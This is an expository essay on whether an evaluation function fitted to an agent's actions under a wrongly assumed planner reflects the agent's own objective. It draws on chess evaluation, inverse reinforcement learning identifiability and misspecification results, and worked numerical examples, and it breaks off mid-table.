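# Whether an evaluation function fitted to an agent's actions is the agent's own when the assumed planner is wrong

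## What it means to fit an evaluation function to an agent's actions

An evaluation function gives each state of a game or task a number for how good that state is. Chess programs have used evaluation functions since the middle of the twentieth century because no machine can follow every line of play to the end, so the program has to estimate the value of the positions where its search stops. An observer can also infer an evaluation function from an agent's actions. The observer assumes that the agent plans by some search procedure, then looks for the evaluation function with which this procedure would have produced the same actions. The result is called the fitted evaluation function. The agent may also have an evaluation function that it computes and acts on, called its internal evaluation. Both can account for every observed action and still be different functions.

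### The terms, by way of chess

In chess, a state is the position on the board, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether the king has moved. An action is a legal move. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function scores single steps or outcomes, and so represents what the player wants. The obvious choice for chess is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every move that doesn't end the game.

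The value function is the total future reward to expect from a state under a given policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the state and $G_t$ the sum of all rewards from time $t$ onwards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. The superscript matters. The same position can be worth a great deal to a grandmaster and very little to a beginner, because the two will go on to play it differently.

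Nobody can work out the value of a typical chess position by brute calculation. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) put the number of continuations from the opening position at about $10^{120}$ and proposed a crude formula as a substitute. Each side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It loses half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each available move. The score is one side's total minus the other's. Shannon described the half and the tenth as rough estimates. This formula is an evaluation function, which is at best a stand-in for a value function. It is not a reward function, because having a queen does not win the game.

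An evaluation function only scores positions, so choosing a move also requires a planner, the procedure that turns an evaluation or reward function into actions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classic game program as an evaluation function paired with a search function, which simulates the look-ahead many human players do in their heads. Shannon's simplest planner looks one move ahead. It tries each legal move, scores the resulting position and plays the move with the highest score. A deeper planner also considers the opponent's replies. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, and plays the move for which that lowest score is highest. Passing scores from later positions back to the present choice is called backup, and this backup rule is minimax.

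Shannon pointed out that a programmer can change the machine's style by altering the coefficients, and its strength by altering the depth of calculation. So the moves depend on at least two settings, and someone who sees only the moves has to separate the effects of those settings.

### The recipe

Fitting takes four steps.

1. Choose a planner, for instance a search to a fixed depth with a fixed backup rule.
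2. Give the evaluation function adjustable weights, such as one number per type of chess piece.
3. For each observed action, compute the probability that this planner would have chosen it with the current weights.
4. Adjust the weights until the whole record of actions is as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

The third step needs a planner with some noise. A planner that never errs gives probability zero to any move it would not have made, so a single such move in the record rules out the weights. The usual remedy is to assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their scaled value.

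Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, applied the recipe to gpt-oss-20b, a language model, as it found its way around a 9-by-9 grid rendered in text. The model had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal, with four possible moves at each step. The assumed planner looks one step ahead:

$$p_{\theta}(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, g_{\theta}(T(s,a)))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, g_{\theta}(T(s,a')))}$$

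Here $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, $g_{\theta}$ is the evaluation function with weights $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours higher-scoring moves. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, and at a very large $\beta$ it nearly always picks the highest-scoring move. The evaluation function is a weighted sum of features that the team computed from the language model's internal activations. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every state's score changes none of them. The team therefore treats the ordering of the candidate moves as meaningful, but not their absolute scores.

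On held-out states, the fitted function predicted the model's move 45.2% of the time when the model reasoned first and 29.2% of the time when it had to answer at once. Uniform guessing among four moves would give 25%. In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, the team replaced the agent's moves with optimal ones and changed nothing else, and test accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The features and the one-step form can therefore express a good ordering of states, but the agent's own moves did not follow an ordering of that form very closely. Random sampling of the agent's answers may explain some of this. The agent may also not choose by comparing next states at all, and the accuracy figure cannot separate these explanations.

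Fitting an evaluation function is harder when the assumed search has random parts that nobody can observe. In *A Proposal for Behavior Prediction via Estimating Agents' Evaluation Functions*, Loftin and Roberts (2015) assumed a Monte Carlo search, in which the agent imagines a fixed number of action sequences, scores the state at the end of each, and increasingly favours moves with high average scores so far. The observer never learns which sequences the agent imagined, so the probability of an action is a sum over every search that could have led to it, far too many to list. Their proposed program instead samples searches that end in the observed action under the current weights, improves the weights as though those searches had really happened, then repeats both steps. They had not yet implemented it. They assumed a planner because a goal is often simpler to represent than the full set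 of actions that serve it, so a fitted goal plus a planner should cope better with situations missing from the data.

The first step is an assumption that the later steps take for granted. Some researchers loosen it. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) infers both the agent's rewards and how much computation it uses. It shows why this is needed with the example of routes through a maze that no reward function could make optimal but that a short-sighted planner easily explains. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) instead fixes one heuristic function and considers several candidate backup rules. Both papers still fix part of the agent by assumption to estimate the rest.

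### Three things the result might be taken for

The least ambitious reading is that the fitted function is a component in a predictor of actions. Loftin and Roberts aimed only to predict actions. They wrote that the predictions can be accurate even if the agent does not use their planning algorithm, and that the fitted function therefore "may not actually represent the true evaluation function."

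On a second reading, the fitted function describes what the agent is trying to achieve. Finding such a description is a common aim in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this aim from imitation, where the learned reward need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) is about understanding rather than imitation, since its observer has to determine the true reward function that a learner is optimising. To infer aims from actions, the observer needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how reward or evaluation leads to a policy. The model is misspecified when that assumption does not match how the agent really chooses.

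Even with a perfect model of an agent's behaviour, it is hard to infer the agent's aims from its evaluation function. Shannon's chess evaluation function gives a queen 9 points, but his machine would give up its queen for a checkmate within its range of calculation. Although the 9 is really in the program, someone who interpreted it as a desire for queens would misunderstand the machine.

The most demanding reading takes the fitted function as a description of what the agent computes. This can be right only if the agent has an internal evaluation function, and some agents may not. Shannon considered a chess machine that looks up the right move for each position in a dictionary, and dismissed it only because the dictionary would need around $10^{43}$ entries. Such a machine has no evaluation function and does no search, but the recipe would still return a set of weights if applied to its games.

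Researchers can easily slide from one reading to another within a single paper. Okcu and colleagues interpret their fitted function as the agent's "inferred subjective value" of a state, and use it to measure how much value the agent loses by its choice, given what it seems to believe about its position. In their limitations section, they say more carefully that the method recovers an inferred preference structure "rather than the model's true value function". The same caution applies to the measured loss, since any error in the fitted scores carries over into it.

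### A worked example

For example, an agent might play a small solitaire board game in which it makes two moves in a row. Action L leads to state *l*, and action R leads to state *r*. The agent's own evaluation function gives *l* a score of 2 and *r* a score of 5. The agent can move from *l* to states that score 3 and 9, and from *r* to states that score 6 and 7.

An agent that looks two steps ahead picks L because the best score it can reach by that route is 9, against 7 by the other. An observer who assumes the agent looks only one step ahead can explain this choice only by concluding that the agent scores *l* higher than *r*. In fact, the agent scores *r* higher than *l*.

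Adding noise to the agent's choices lets us measure the size of the error. Suppose the agent is Boltzmann-rational over the scores that its search returns, with $\beta = 1$. It then picks L with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.88. With unlimited observations of this choice and the same $\beta$, the one-step observer can match that probability exactly by placing *l* two points above *r*. But the agent's own difference between the states is −3, not +2. The +2 is 9 minus 7, the difference between the scores that the agent's search returns. The observer has included the agent's second step of search in the score of the first state. This works for any numbers, because a shallow planner can use whatever a deeper search returns for a move as the score of the next state.

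The difference shows up when the rules change or the agent plans less far ahead. If a new rule forbids the move from *l* to the state worth 9, the agent compares 3 with 7 and switches to R. States *l* and *r* keep their fitted scores, so the fitted model still predicts L. If the agent instead plays under the old rules but looks only one step ahead, perhaps because it is short of time, it compares 2 with 5 and picks R, and the fitted model is wrong again.

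| Situation | What the agent compares, L against R | Agent's probability of L | Fitted model's probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 9 against 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| State worth 9 removed | 3 against 7 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Agent looks one step ahead | 2 against 5 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

An observer with the right planner and the right scores would have predicted both switches. Other parts of the planner matter besides depth. If an opponent made the second move and played for the lowest score, as in Shannon's chess planner, an agent with the same evaluation function and the same two steps of lookahead would compare 3 with 6 and choose R from the start.

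What the observer got wrong depends on how we read the fitted function. It predicted the agent's actions well until the game or the agent changed. The observer can also fairly conclude from it that the agent would rather be at *l* than at *r*, as long as the agent can still reach the 9. But it puts the numbers the agent assigns to those two states in the wrong order.

### What the numbers are supposed to measure

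Someone who could read the 2 and the 5 directly from inside the player would still have to decide what they measure. In a one-player puzzle, an evaluation function estimates the length of the shortest path to the goal, and anyone can check how accurate it is. Game researchers did not agree on what it measures in a two-player game. In *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* (1987), Abramson and Korf complained that the literature was uniformly vague, with authors writing of the "worth", "merit", "strength", "quality" or "promise" of a position.

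One popular school held that an evaluation function should estimate the true minimax value, the result of perfect play by both sides. Outside the endgame, nobody could compute that value to check the estimate. Others judged an evaluation function by the quality of play it produced. Abramson and Korf objected that a match between two programs compares "entire control strategies, not just evaluation functions", since the backup rule and search depth also affect the result. An observer who fits a function to an agent's moves has the same difficulty, because the backup rule and search depth also affect which moves the agent chooses.

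They proposed that an evaluation function should estimate the expected outcome if both sides played at random from the current position onwards. This worked rather well, although random play sounds absurd as a model of a competent player. In the board game Othello, a player that estimated this quantity by sampling random games beat a standard hand-designed function 48 games to 2, with neither side looking ahead. They also fitted the coefficients of a simpler Othello function to the sampled estimates and entered two such functions in a tournament against two with coefficients chosen by experts. Each pair played 400 games, at lookahead depths from 0 to 3, and none of the four proved substantially stronger than the others. Functions with random coefficients lost badly, so the choice of coefficients did matter. The tournament shows that functions built to estimate different things can produce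 play of similar quality, though not necessarily the same moves.

The meaning of the number has kept changing. The developers of the chess engine Stockfish used to report its evaluations in pawns, so a score of 1 meant a one-pawn advantage. They now scale the score so that 1 means a 50% chance of winning, based on games the engine played against an equally strong copy of itself at a set speed. The score that users see is also the output of a search, so it corresponds to the 9 and the 7 in the example above, not to the 2 and the 5. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change how a minimax player ranks moves, so an observer could not work out from any record of its games which unit its evaluation function used.

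If an observer assumes the wrong planner for an agent, is the evaluation function that best reproduces the agent's actions the agent's own in any sense, or does it only predict what the agent does?

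## Why accurate prediction does not single out one evaluation function

In the L and R example, the one-step observer could match a two-step agent exactly because the agent's search had already computed the numbers the observer needed. The same match is possible at any search depth. Suppose an agent searches $d$ steps ahead and scores the states where its search stops with an evaluation function $v$. Let $u(s)$ be the score the search gives state $s$ by looking $d-1$ steps ahead from $s$ and passing the values of $v$ back. A planner that looks one step ahead and scores the next state with $u$ then makes the same choices as the agent in every state.

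### Folding a search into the scores

For a one-player task, one step of backup is

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step, $P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the discount on later rewards. Doing this $d-1$ times gives $u=T^{d-1}v$. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the $d$-step planner's choice is

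$$\arg\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s')\Big]$$

which is the rule of a one-step planner with evaluation function $u$. The proof only regroups terms: choosing the best sequence of $d$ actions is the same as choosing the best first action, given the best continuation after each. Efroni and colleagues wanted better learning algorithms, and used the identity to carry proofs about one-step planners over to deeper ones.

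The identity implies that an observer who assumes too shallow a search can still fit the agent perfectly, provided the fitted function can assign any number to any state. More data will not expose the mistake. Noise in the agent's choices doesn't help either, as the L and R example showed. The same argument applies to minimax backup in two-player games.

In one sense, $u$ is the agent's own, because an agent that actually runs a tree search computes $u$ for the states it could move to next. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 paper on the same kind of planner, points out that the search produces these backed-up values "for free" at the states one step from the root. But $u$ is an output of the search, while $v$, the agent's evaluation function, is an input. When a two-step search continues past the next states, it does not use $v$ there, so the agent's choice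 gives no information about the values $v$ assigns to them. As in the L and R example, $u$ also changes with the rules even if $v$ stays the same.

The construction requires a fixed search depth. If an agent searches further from tense positions than from quiet ones, the same next state can receive different scores depending on where the agent came from, and a single $u$ may not reproduce both. This can sometimes be detected from behaviour. Suppose the agent can reach $x$ and $y$ from two different states, with no rewards along the way, and it usually picks $x$ from one and $y$ from the other. A one-step planner with a fixed evaluation function cannot do that, and neither can a deeper planner of fixed depth, because it is equivalent to a one-step planner.

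### When the assumed search is too deep

The opposite mistake, assuming that the agent searches deeper than it does, is easier to catch. Suppose $x$ and $y$ each allow only one move, and both moves lead to $z$. An agent that looks one step ahead scores $x$ at 4 and $y$ at 1, so with $\beta=1$ it picks $x$ about 95% of the time. An observer who assumes a two-step search backs up the same score from $z$ to both $x$ and $y$, so the observer's model predicts 50% whatever score it gives $z$.

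More generally, if every state the agent can reach in one move from $x$ can also be reached in one move from $y$, a two-step planner in a one-player game can never prefer $x$ to $y$, because $y$ allows all the same continuations, but a one-step agent can.

This check is unavailable in a game where no two lines of play ever reach the same state, because the observer can give each state the score that the agent gives to the state before it. A two-step planner with this function chooses the same moves as the one-step agent, except near the end of the game, where the search may run out of moves. The fitted function then attaches every score to the wrong state. In chess, by contrast, different move orders often lead to the same position, so an observer who assumes too much depth has at least some chance of seeing a misfit.

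That chance depends on allowing scores only where the search stops. If the observer can also assign rewards to single steps, as inverse reinforcement learning normally allows, a reward of 3 for moving from $x$ to $z$ restores the fit. A good fit with a shallow planner is therefore weak evidence that the agent plans shallowly, and a bad fit with a deep planner counts against that planner only if the observer has restricted the rewards.

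### What happens with only a few features

In practice observers fit a few weights rather than a separate number for every state, and this restriction changes how the error appears.

An agent in a coin-collecting game might look two steps ahead and have an evaluation function that counts only the coins it holds. The backed-up score of a state is then the coins held plus the largest pile within reach of the next move. An observer who assumes one step of lookahead, and uses those two quantities as features, gets a perfect fit with a weight of 1 on each. The second weight comes from the agent's search, not its evaluation function, but the observer would naturally conclude that the agent values being near a pile for its own sake. That conclusion will mislead the observer as soon as something stops the agent from picking up the pile.

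Now suppose the observer leaves out the pile feature, and the record contains two kinds of choice in equal numbers:

| The agent's options | What its search compares | How often it picks the 4 coins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 coins, or 3 coins with a pile of 2 in reach | 4 against 5 | 27% |
| 4 coins, or 3 coins with no pile in reach | 4 against 3 | 73% |

This observer treats both as choices between 4 coins and 3, so it must fit a single weight to both. The best fit matches the average, 50%, which means a weight of zero. The observer therefore concludes that the agent is indifferent to coins, even though the agent's evaluation function counts only coins.

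Someone who checks the two kinds of choice separately can at least see the mismatch here. Adding the pile feature makes the predictions perfect and corrects the weight on coins, but it also introduces a false weight on piles. An observer who kept adding features until the fit was good would stop there and see no sign of the error. A large fitted weight on mobility in chess could be wrong in the same way, since a player might not value mobility itself but see the captures it makes possible.

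### Planners and rewards

All of these agents plan by search and prefer higher scores to lower ones. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming either. They define a planner as any function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, so $p$ includes all of a person's rationality, bias and habit. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume the observer knows $\pi$ completely, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up.

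Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. The proof, which they call trivial, is to let the planner return $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. It follows that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

They then give three pairs that fit every policy. A man who buys a lottery ticket every Friday will do as an illustration. Most people would say that he wants money and overestimates his chances. The other descriptions are:

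- **A greedy planner with a made-to-measure reward.** He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else. He buys tickets because buying tickets on Fridays is what he wants.
- **A planner that ignores reward.** The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner simply outputs his policy. He wants nothing and buys the ticket anyway.
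- **An anti-rational planner with the reward negated.** He hates buying tickets, and always does what he hates most.

An observer who fits an evaluation function $g$ to a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices cannot tell from those choices whether the agent seeks high scores under $g$ or low scores under $-g$, because the choices depend only on the product $\beta g$, and $\beta g=(-\beta)(-g)$. Observers rule out the second interpretation by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, a sensible assumption that does not come from the data.

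Mindermann and Armstrong stress that this ambiguity is worse than the familiar ones. Shifting or rescaling a reward function is harmless, as it is for an evaluation function. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove other ambiguities, but this need not help when the agent's rationality is unknown, because a planner can be chosen to fit whatever the agent does in each new environment. They also consider a helper that tries to serve the person's reward function without knowing it. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

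### Whether simplicity picks the right pair

Mindermann and Armstrong argue in two stages that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs its planner and reward function (Kolmogorov complexity).

The first stage is close to a proof. In the shortest pair compatible with the policy, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs. Each odd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair. Negating both halves of the correct pair also adds very little to its length. All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the correct pair could be the single symbol 0.

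The second stage, which they present as a conjecture, is that the correct pair is much longer than the shortest. A pair that agrees with human judgement has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. They give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers had this effect, and it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner has to get the size of every such effect right. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so making them appears to require information that the policy doesn't contain.

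This second stage has a gap. The complexity of the correct pair matters only if something shorter generates the same policy. Human behaviour is itself very complicated, and perhaps the most compact way to generate it is to represent what people want and how they pursue it. The odd pairs, which have to contain the policy, would then be slightly longer than the correct one. Extra information also does not imply extra length. For example, the shortest program for a table of planetary positions may well contain a law of gravity, which implies a great deal that is not in the table.

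Another objection, that the argument would rule out physics, rests on a good but limited comparison. A physicist who explains events by laws and starting conditions could instead propose a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, with no starting conditions. Nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in science. But physicists can test rival theories by their predictions, whereas these planner-reward pairs all predict the same actions in every situation, including ones nobody has tried.

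The negated pair is harder to dismiss. It may be no longer than the correct one, since "take the lowest" is about as short as "take the highest". If it is ten bits longer, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes the correct pair about a thousand times more probable. But that ratio comes entirely from the choice of programming language, and observing more behaviour cannot change it, because both pairs fit the behaviour equally well.

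Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation cannot supply. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Relying on what people say about themselves also requires an assumption, because speech is behaviour too. If the lottery player admits that the tickets are a waste of money, the observer has to assume that the player is sincere. That assumption is mild, and probably a good one for most people most of the time.

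An appendix to the paper suggests another way to resolve the ambiguity, which is to inspect the agent's reasoning. For example, a poker player who calls a bet may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her reasoning differs between the two cases even though her action is the same, so someone who could inspect it might find out which is true, provided they understood what its parts represented.

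The first theorem is true, but it treats every conceivable planner equally, which no observer does in practice. An observer who assumes a two-step search with positive $\beta$ has already excluded the odd pairs. The theorem shows that the observer chose to exclude them and that a perfect fit does not justify that choice.

### The right planner still leaves a choice

Even an observer who assumes the right planner may not find a unique evaluation function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this ambiguity separately from the error of assuming a wrong behavioural model.

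Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured it for an agent that plans indefinitely far ahead and gets a small bonus for keeping its choices random, which makes it Boltzmann-rational over long-run values. The observer knows the rules, the discount $\gamma$, the size $\lambda$ of the bonus and the exact policy $\pi$. Choose any function $v$ of the state whatsoever. Then exactly one reward function gives the agent both the policy $\pi$ and the value function $v$:

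$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

A policy contains too few numbers to determine a reward function. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ numbers, but a policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining $n$ numbers, one per state, are the values $v(s)$, so in this setting the policy gives no information about the value function.

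Any two of these reward functions differ by potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Potential shaping assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses that potential when it leaves.

Suppose an agent chooses between $x$ and $y$, each followed by a single forced move that ends the game. The discount is 0.9. The second reward function below comes from the first by giving $x$ a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0.

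| | Reward for entering | Reward for leaving | Total, seen from the start | Value once there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, first reward function | 0 | 5 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 5 |
| $x$, second reward function | 9 | −5 | 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | −5 |
| $y$, under either | 0 | 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 4 |

Both versions of the agent use the same planner, which the observer knows. With $\beta=1$, both choose $x$ about 71% of the time, even though $x$ is a better place to be than $y$ in one version and a much worse one in the other.

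The equivalence holds only for an agent that looks to the end of the game. An agent that considered only the immediate reward would be indifferent under the first function and strongly prefer $x$ under the second. This matters because a common way to settle the ambiguity is to set $v$ to a constant, which makes the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ plus a constant. The more likely the agent is to take an action in a given state, the higher that action's reward, much as in Mindermann and Armstrong's greedy pair. The effects of the agent's foresight are therefore all attributed to its rewards. Cao and colleagues observe that popular methods implicitly set $v$ to a constant, and so "make the tacit assumption that the demonstrator agent is myopic".

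This ambiguity can be resolved, unlike the one about planners. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward function determine that function up to a constant, if the agents have different discounts or face different rules, and the difference affects their choices in enough ways. In the example, changing the discount to 0.5 gives $x$ a total of 2.5 under the first reward function and 6.5 under the second, while $y$ gets 2 under both. The agent would pick $x$ 62% of the time under the first and 99% under the second. The proof assumes that we know how both agents plan and that the reward function stays the same.

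Even with the correct search depth and unlimited data, more than one evaluation function can fit an agent's actions. An observer learns little about the score of a state that is never the best option in any search. The agent would act the same whether that score were just too low to affect its choice or a thousand lower.

Such differences matter when someone wants to predict behaviour under new conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists inferred Danish car buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used them to predict the effects of a lower tax. The tax had varied little in the past, so the prediction depended on the inferred preferences and the model of choice being right.

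Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, report that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever does least badly for a given use in the worst case across all the functions that fit. When the task is to report a reward function, this can produce one that does not fit the evidence, much as the centre of a ring is not on the ring. The agent certainly does not have such a function, even though it is the safest one to work with.

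## How wrong the planning assumption can be before the inferred objective is wrong

Nobody has an exactly correct model of how a person chooses, and a complicated program can be nearly as hard to model. An observer therefore needs to know whether a nearly correct model of the agent's planning leads to a nearly correct account of its aims. Two groups have studied this mathematically, and their results sound opposed. Skalse and Abate found that the common behavioural models tolerate some errors, but that other errors, however small, remove the guarantee that the inferred reward function has the right optimal policies. A wrong discount on later rewards is one such error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that, under certain conditions, a small error in the model can cause only a small error in the inferred reward.

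Both groups' theorems are about reward functions. They also apply to some fitted evaluation functions, because a planner that looks one step ahead uses the next state's score just as it would use a reward for reaching that state.

### What counts as getting the objective right

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The agent has a reward function $R^*$ and really chooses according to a model $g$, so its policy is $g(R^*)$. The observer believes in a different model $f$ and looks for a reward function $R_H$ that solves

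$$f(R_H)=g(R^*)$$

The observer knows the policy exactly, so there is no sampling error. In the L and R example, $g$ searches two steps ahead and $f$ searches one.

Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to $g$ if, for every $R^*$, every solution $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$. They also require that $f$ works when it is true, and that $f$ can produce every policy $g$ can, since otherwise the equation might have no solution.

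They use two standards of equivalence for reward functions. The weaker requires two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

The stronger standard requires more than ranking outcomes the same way. Suppose one diner scores soup 10, pasta 9 and salad 0, while another scores them 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the dishes in the same order. But a coin toss between soup and salad averages 5 for both diners, so the first prefers pasta to the coin toss and the second prefers the coin toss. Two reward functions that rank every policy the same way, including random ones, must therefore agree on how much better one dish is than another, apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

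Skalse and Abate prove that, in tasks with several steps, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes: multiplying every reward by the same positive number, potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

Most of their results come from one lemma. Provided that assuming the planner $f$ works when the agent does use $f$, the assumption is robust to another planner $g$ exactly when an agent using $g$ behaves as if it had run $f$ on a reward function equivalent to its own. Two reward functions are equivalent if the differences between them are harmless.

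### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate apply the lemma to the three most common behavioural models. The optimal agent always takes a best action. The Boltzmann-rational agent computes long-run values as if its later choices will be optimal, then chooses noisily among actions based on those values. The maximum-entropy agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, and its long-run values include the bonuses it expects later.

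| The observer assumes the agent is | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and its likeliest actions are exactly the optimal ones | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum-entropy | Only those that amount to a change of reward with the same optimal policies | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

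An observer who assumes optimality must treat every action the agent takes, even a rare slip, as a best action. Even when the agent is optimal, its behaviour contains too little information to determine the whole ranking, except in the trivial case of a single choice between two actions.

A wrong $\beta$ does no harm because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate argue that this tolerance for errors of scale is not limited to these models. If a behavioural model is continuous, so that small changes in reward cause small changes in policy, and it ignores the scale of rewards, then shrinking any reward function towards zero leaves the policy unchanged. By continuity, it must also be the policy for zero reward. The model would therefore give the same policy for every reward function, which would make it useless.

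An observer can't safely swap the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, even though they look alike. Suppose one route earns 1 point and allows no further choices, while another earns 0.9 points and then offers ten equally good actions. With a weight of 1 on the entropy bonus and no discounting, those ten options are worth an extra $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 points, to a maximum-entropy agent, so it takes the 0.9-point route about 90% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that this route earns more.

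### An agent with limited search depth

The Boltzmann-rational model has the least restrictive condition in the table, so it is the best case for an observer of an agent that searches to a limited depth. The agent meets this condition only if its most likely action is always optimal, but that action is often suboptimal.

For example, an agent might choose between taking 1 coin, which ends the game, and walking across an empty square to a prize of 3 coins. There is no discounting. If the agent counts only the reward one step ahead and has $\beta=1$, it compares 1 with 0 and takes the coin 73% of the time. An observer who assumes full foresight can match this 73% only if the total for taking the coin is one point higher than the total for walking. If the coin is worth 1, the prize must be worth 0. The observer concludes that the agent doesn't want the prize, but the agent wants it three times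 as much as the coin and can't see it yet. Taking the coin is optimal under the inferred reward function but not under the true one, so the inference fails even the weaker standard.

A limited search doesn't always fail like this. Many such agents use an evaluation function to score the states where the search stops, and if those scores are good enough, the best action still ranks highest. A chess engine would satisfy the condition if it found the best move in every position and gave every other move some small probability, no matter how little of the game tree it searched. The theorem therefore depends on how well the agent chooses, not on whether its method resembles the observer's model.

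Even then, the observer learns only which policies are best. If the agent's search returns 5 and 4 for two actions whose true long-run values are 10 and 1, the observer correctly infers which action is better but thinks the two are almost equally good.

Robustness is a guarantee made in advance, so the condition also has to hold for every reward function the agent might have. For example, a search that works when prizes are close fails when they are far away. An observer who knows something about the agent's rewards can require the condition to hold only for the reward functions that remain possible. Skalse and Abate show that the same framework still applies with this restriction, and that the restriction can sometimes remove every counterexample.

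### When the discount or the rules are slightly wrong

An observer also has to assume how much the agent discounts later rewards and how likely each action is to lead to each state. Skalse and Abate prove that if either assumption is wrong, the inferred objective is no longer guaranteed even to have the right optimal policies. This applies to all three models in the table, and to nearly any other model that is unaffected by potential shaping or by how reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes.

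They added that a discount close to the true one would "presumably" give a similar reward function, and left the question for later. They took it up in a follow-up, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, which replaces exact equivalence with a distance:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert_2$$

Here $s(R)$ is a standardised version of $R$, computed by removing everything that potential shaping or a redistribution over outcomes could have added, then scaling what remains to length 1. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a distance of 0.5 means the two are roughly unrelated. A small distance also limits how much true reward someone could lose by switching to a policy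 that the inferred reward function rates at least as highly as the current one.

With this measure, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if either the discount or the transition probabilities are wrong, however small the error.

The $x$ and $y$ example from the previous section shows why. The agent picks $x$ or $y$, and a forced move then ends the game. Suppose the agent's reward is −900 for entering $x$ and 1,005 for leaving it, and 0 for entering $y$ and 4 for leaving it. The agent's discount factor is 0.9, and the observer assumes it is 0.89.

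| | Value of $x$ | Value of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's rewards, discount 0.9 | −900 + 0.9 × 1,005 = 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Agent's rewards, discount 0.89 | −900 + 0.89 × 1,005 = −5.55 | 3.56 |
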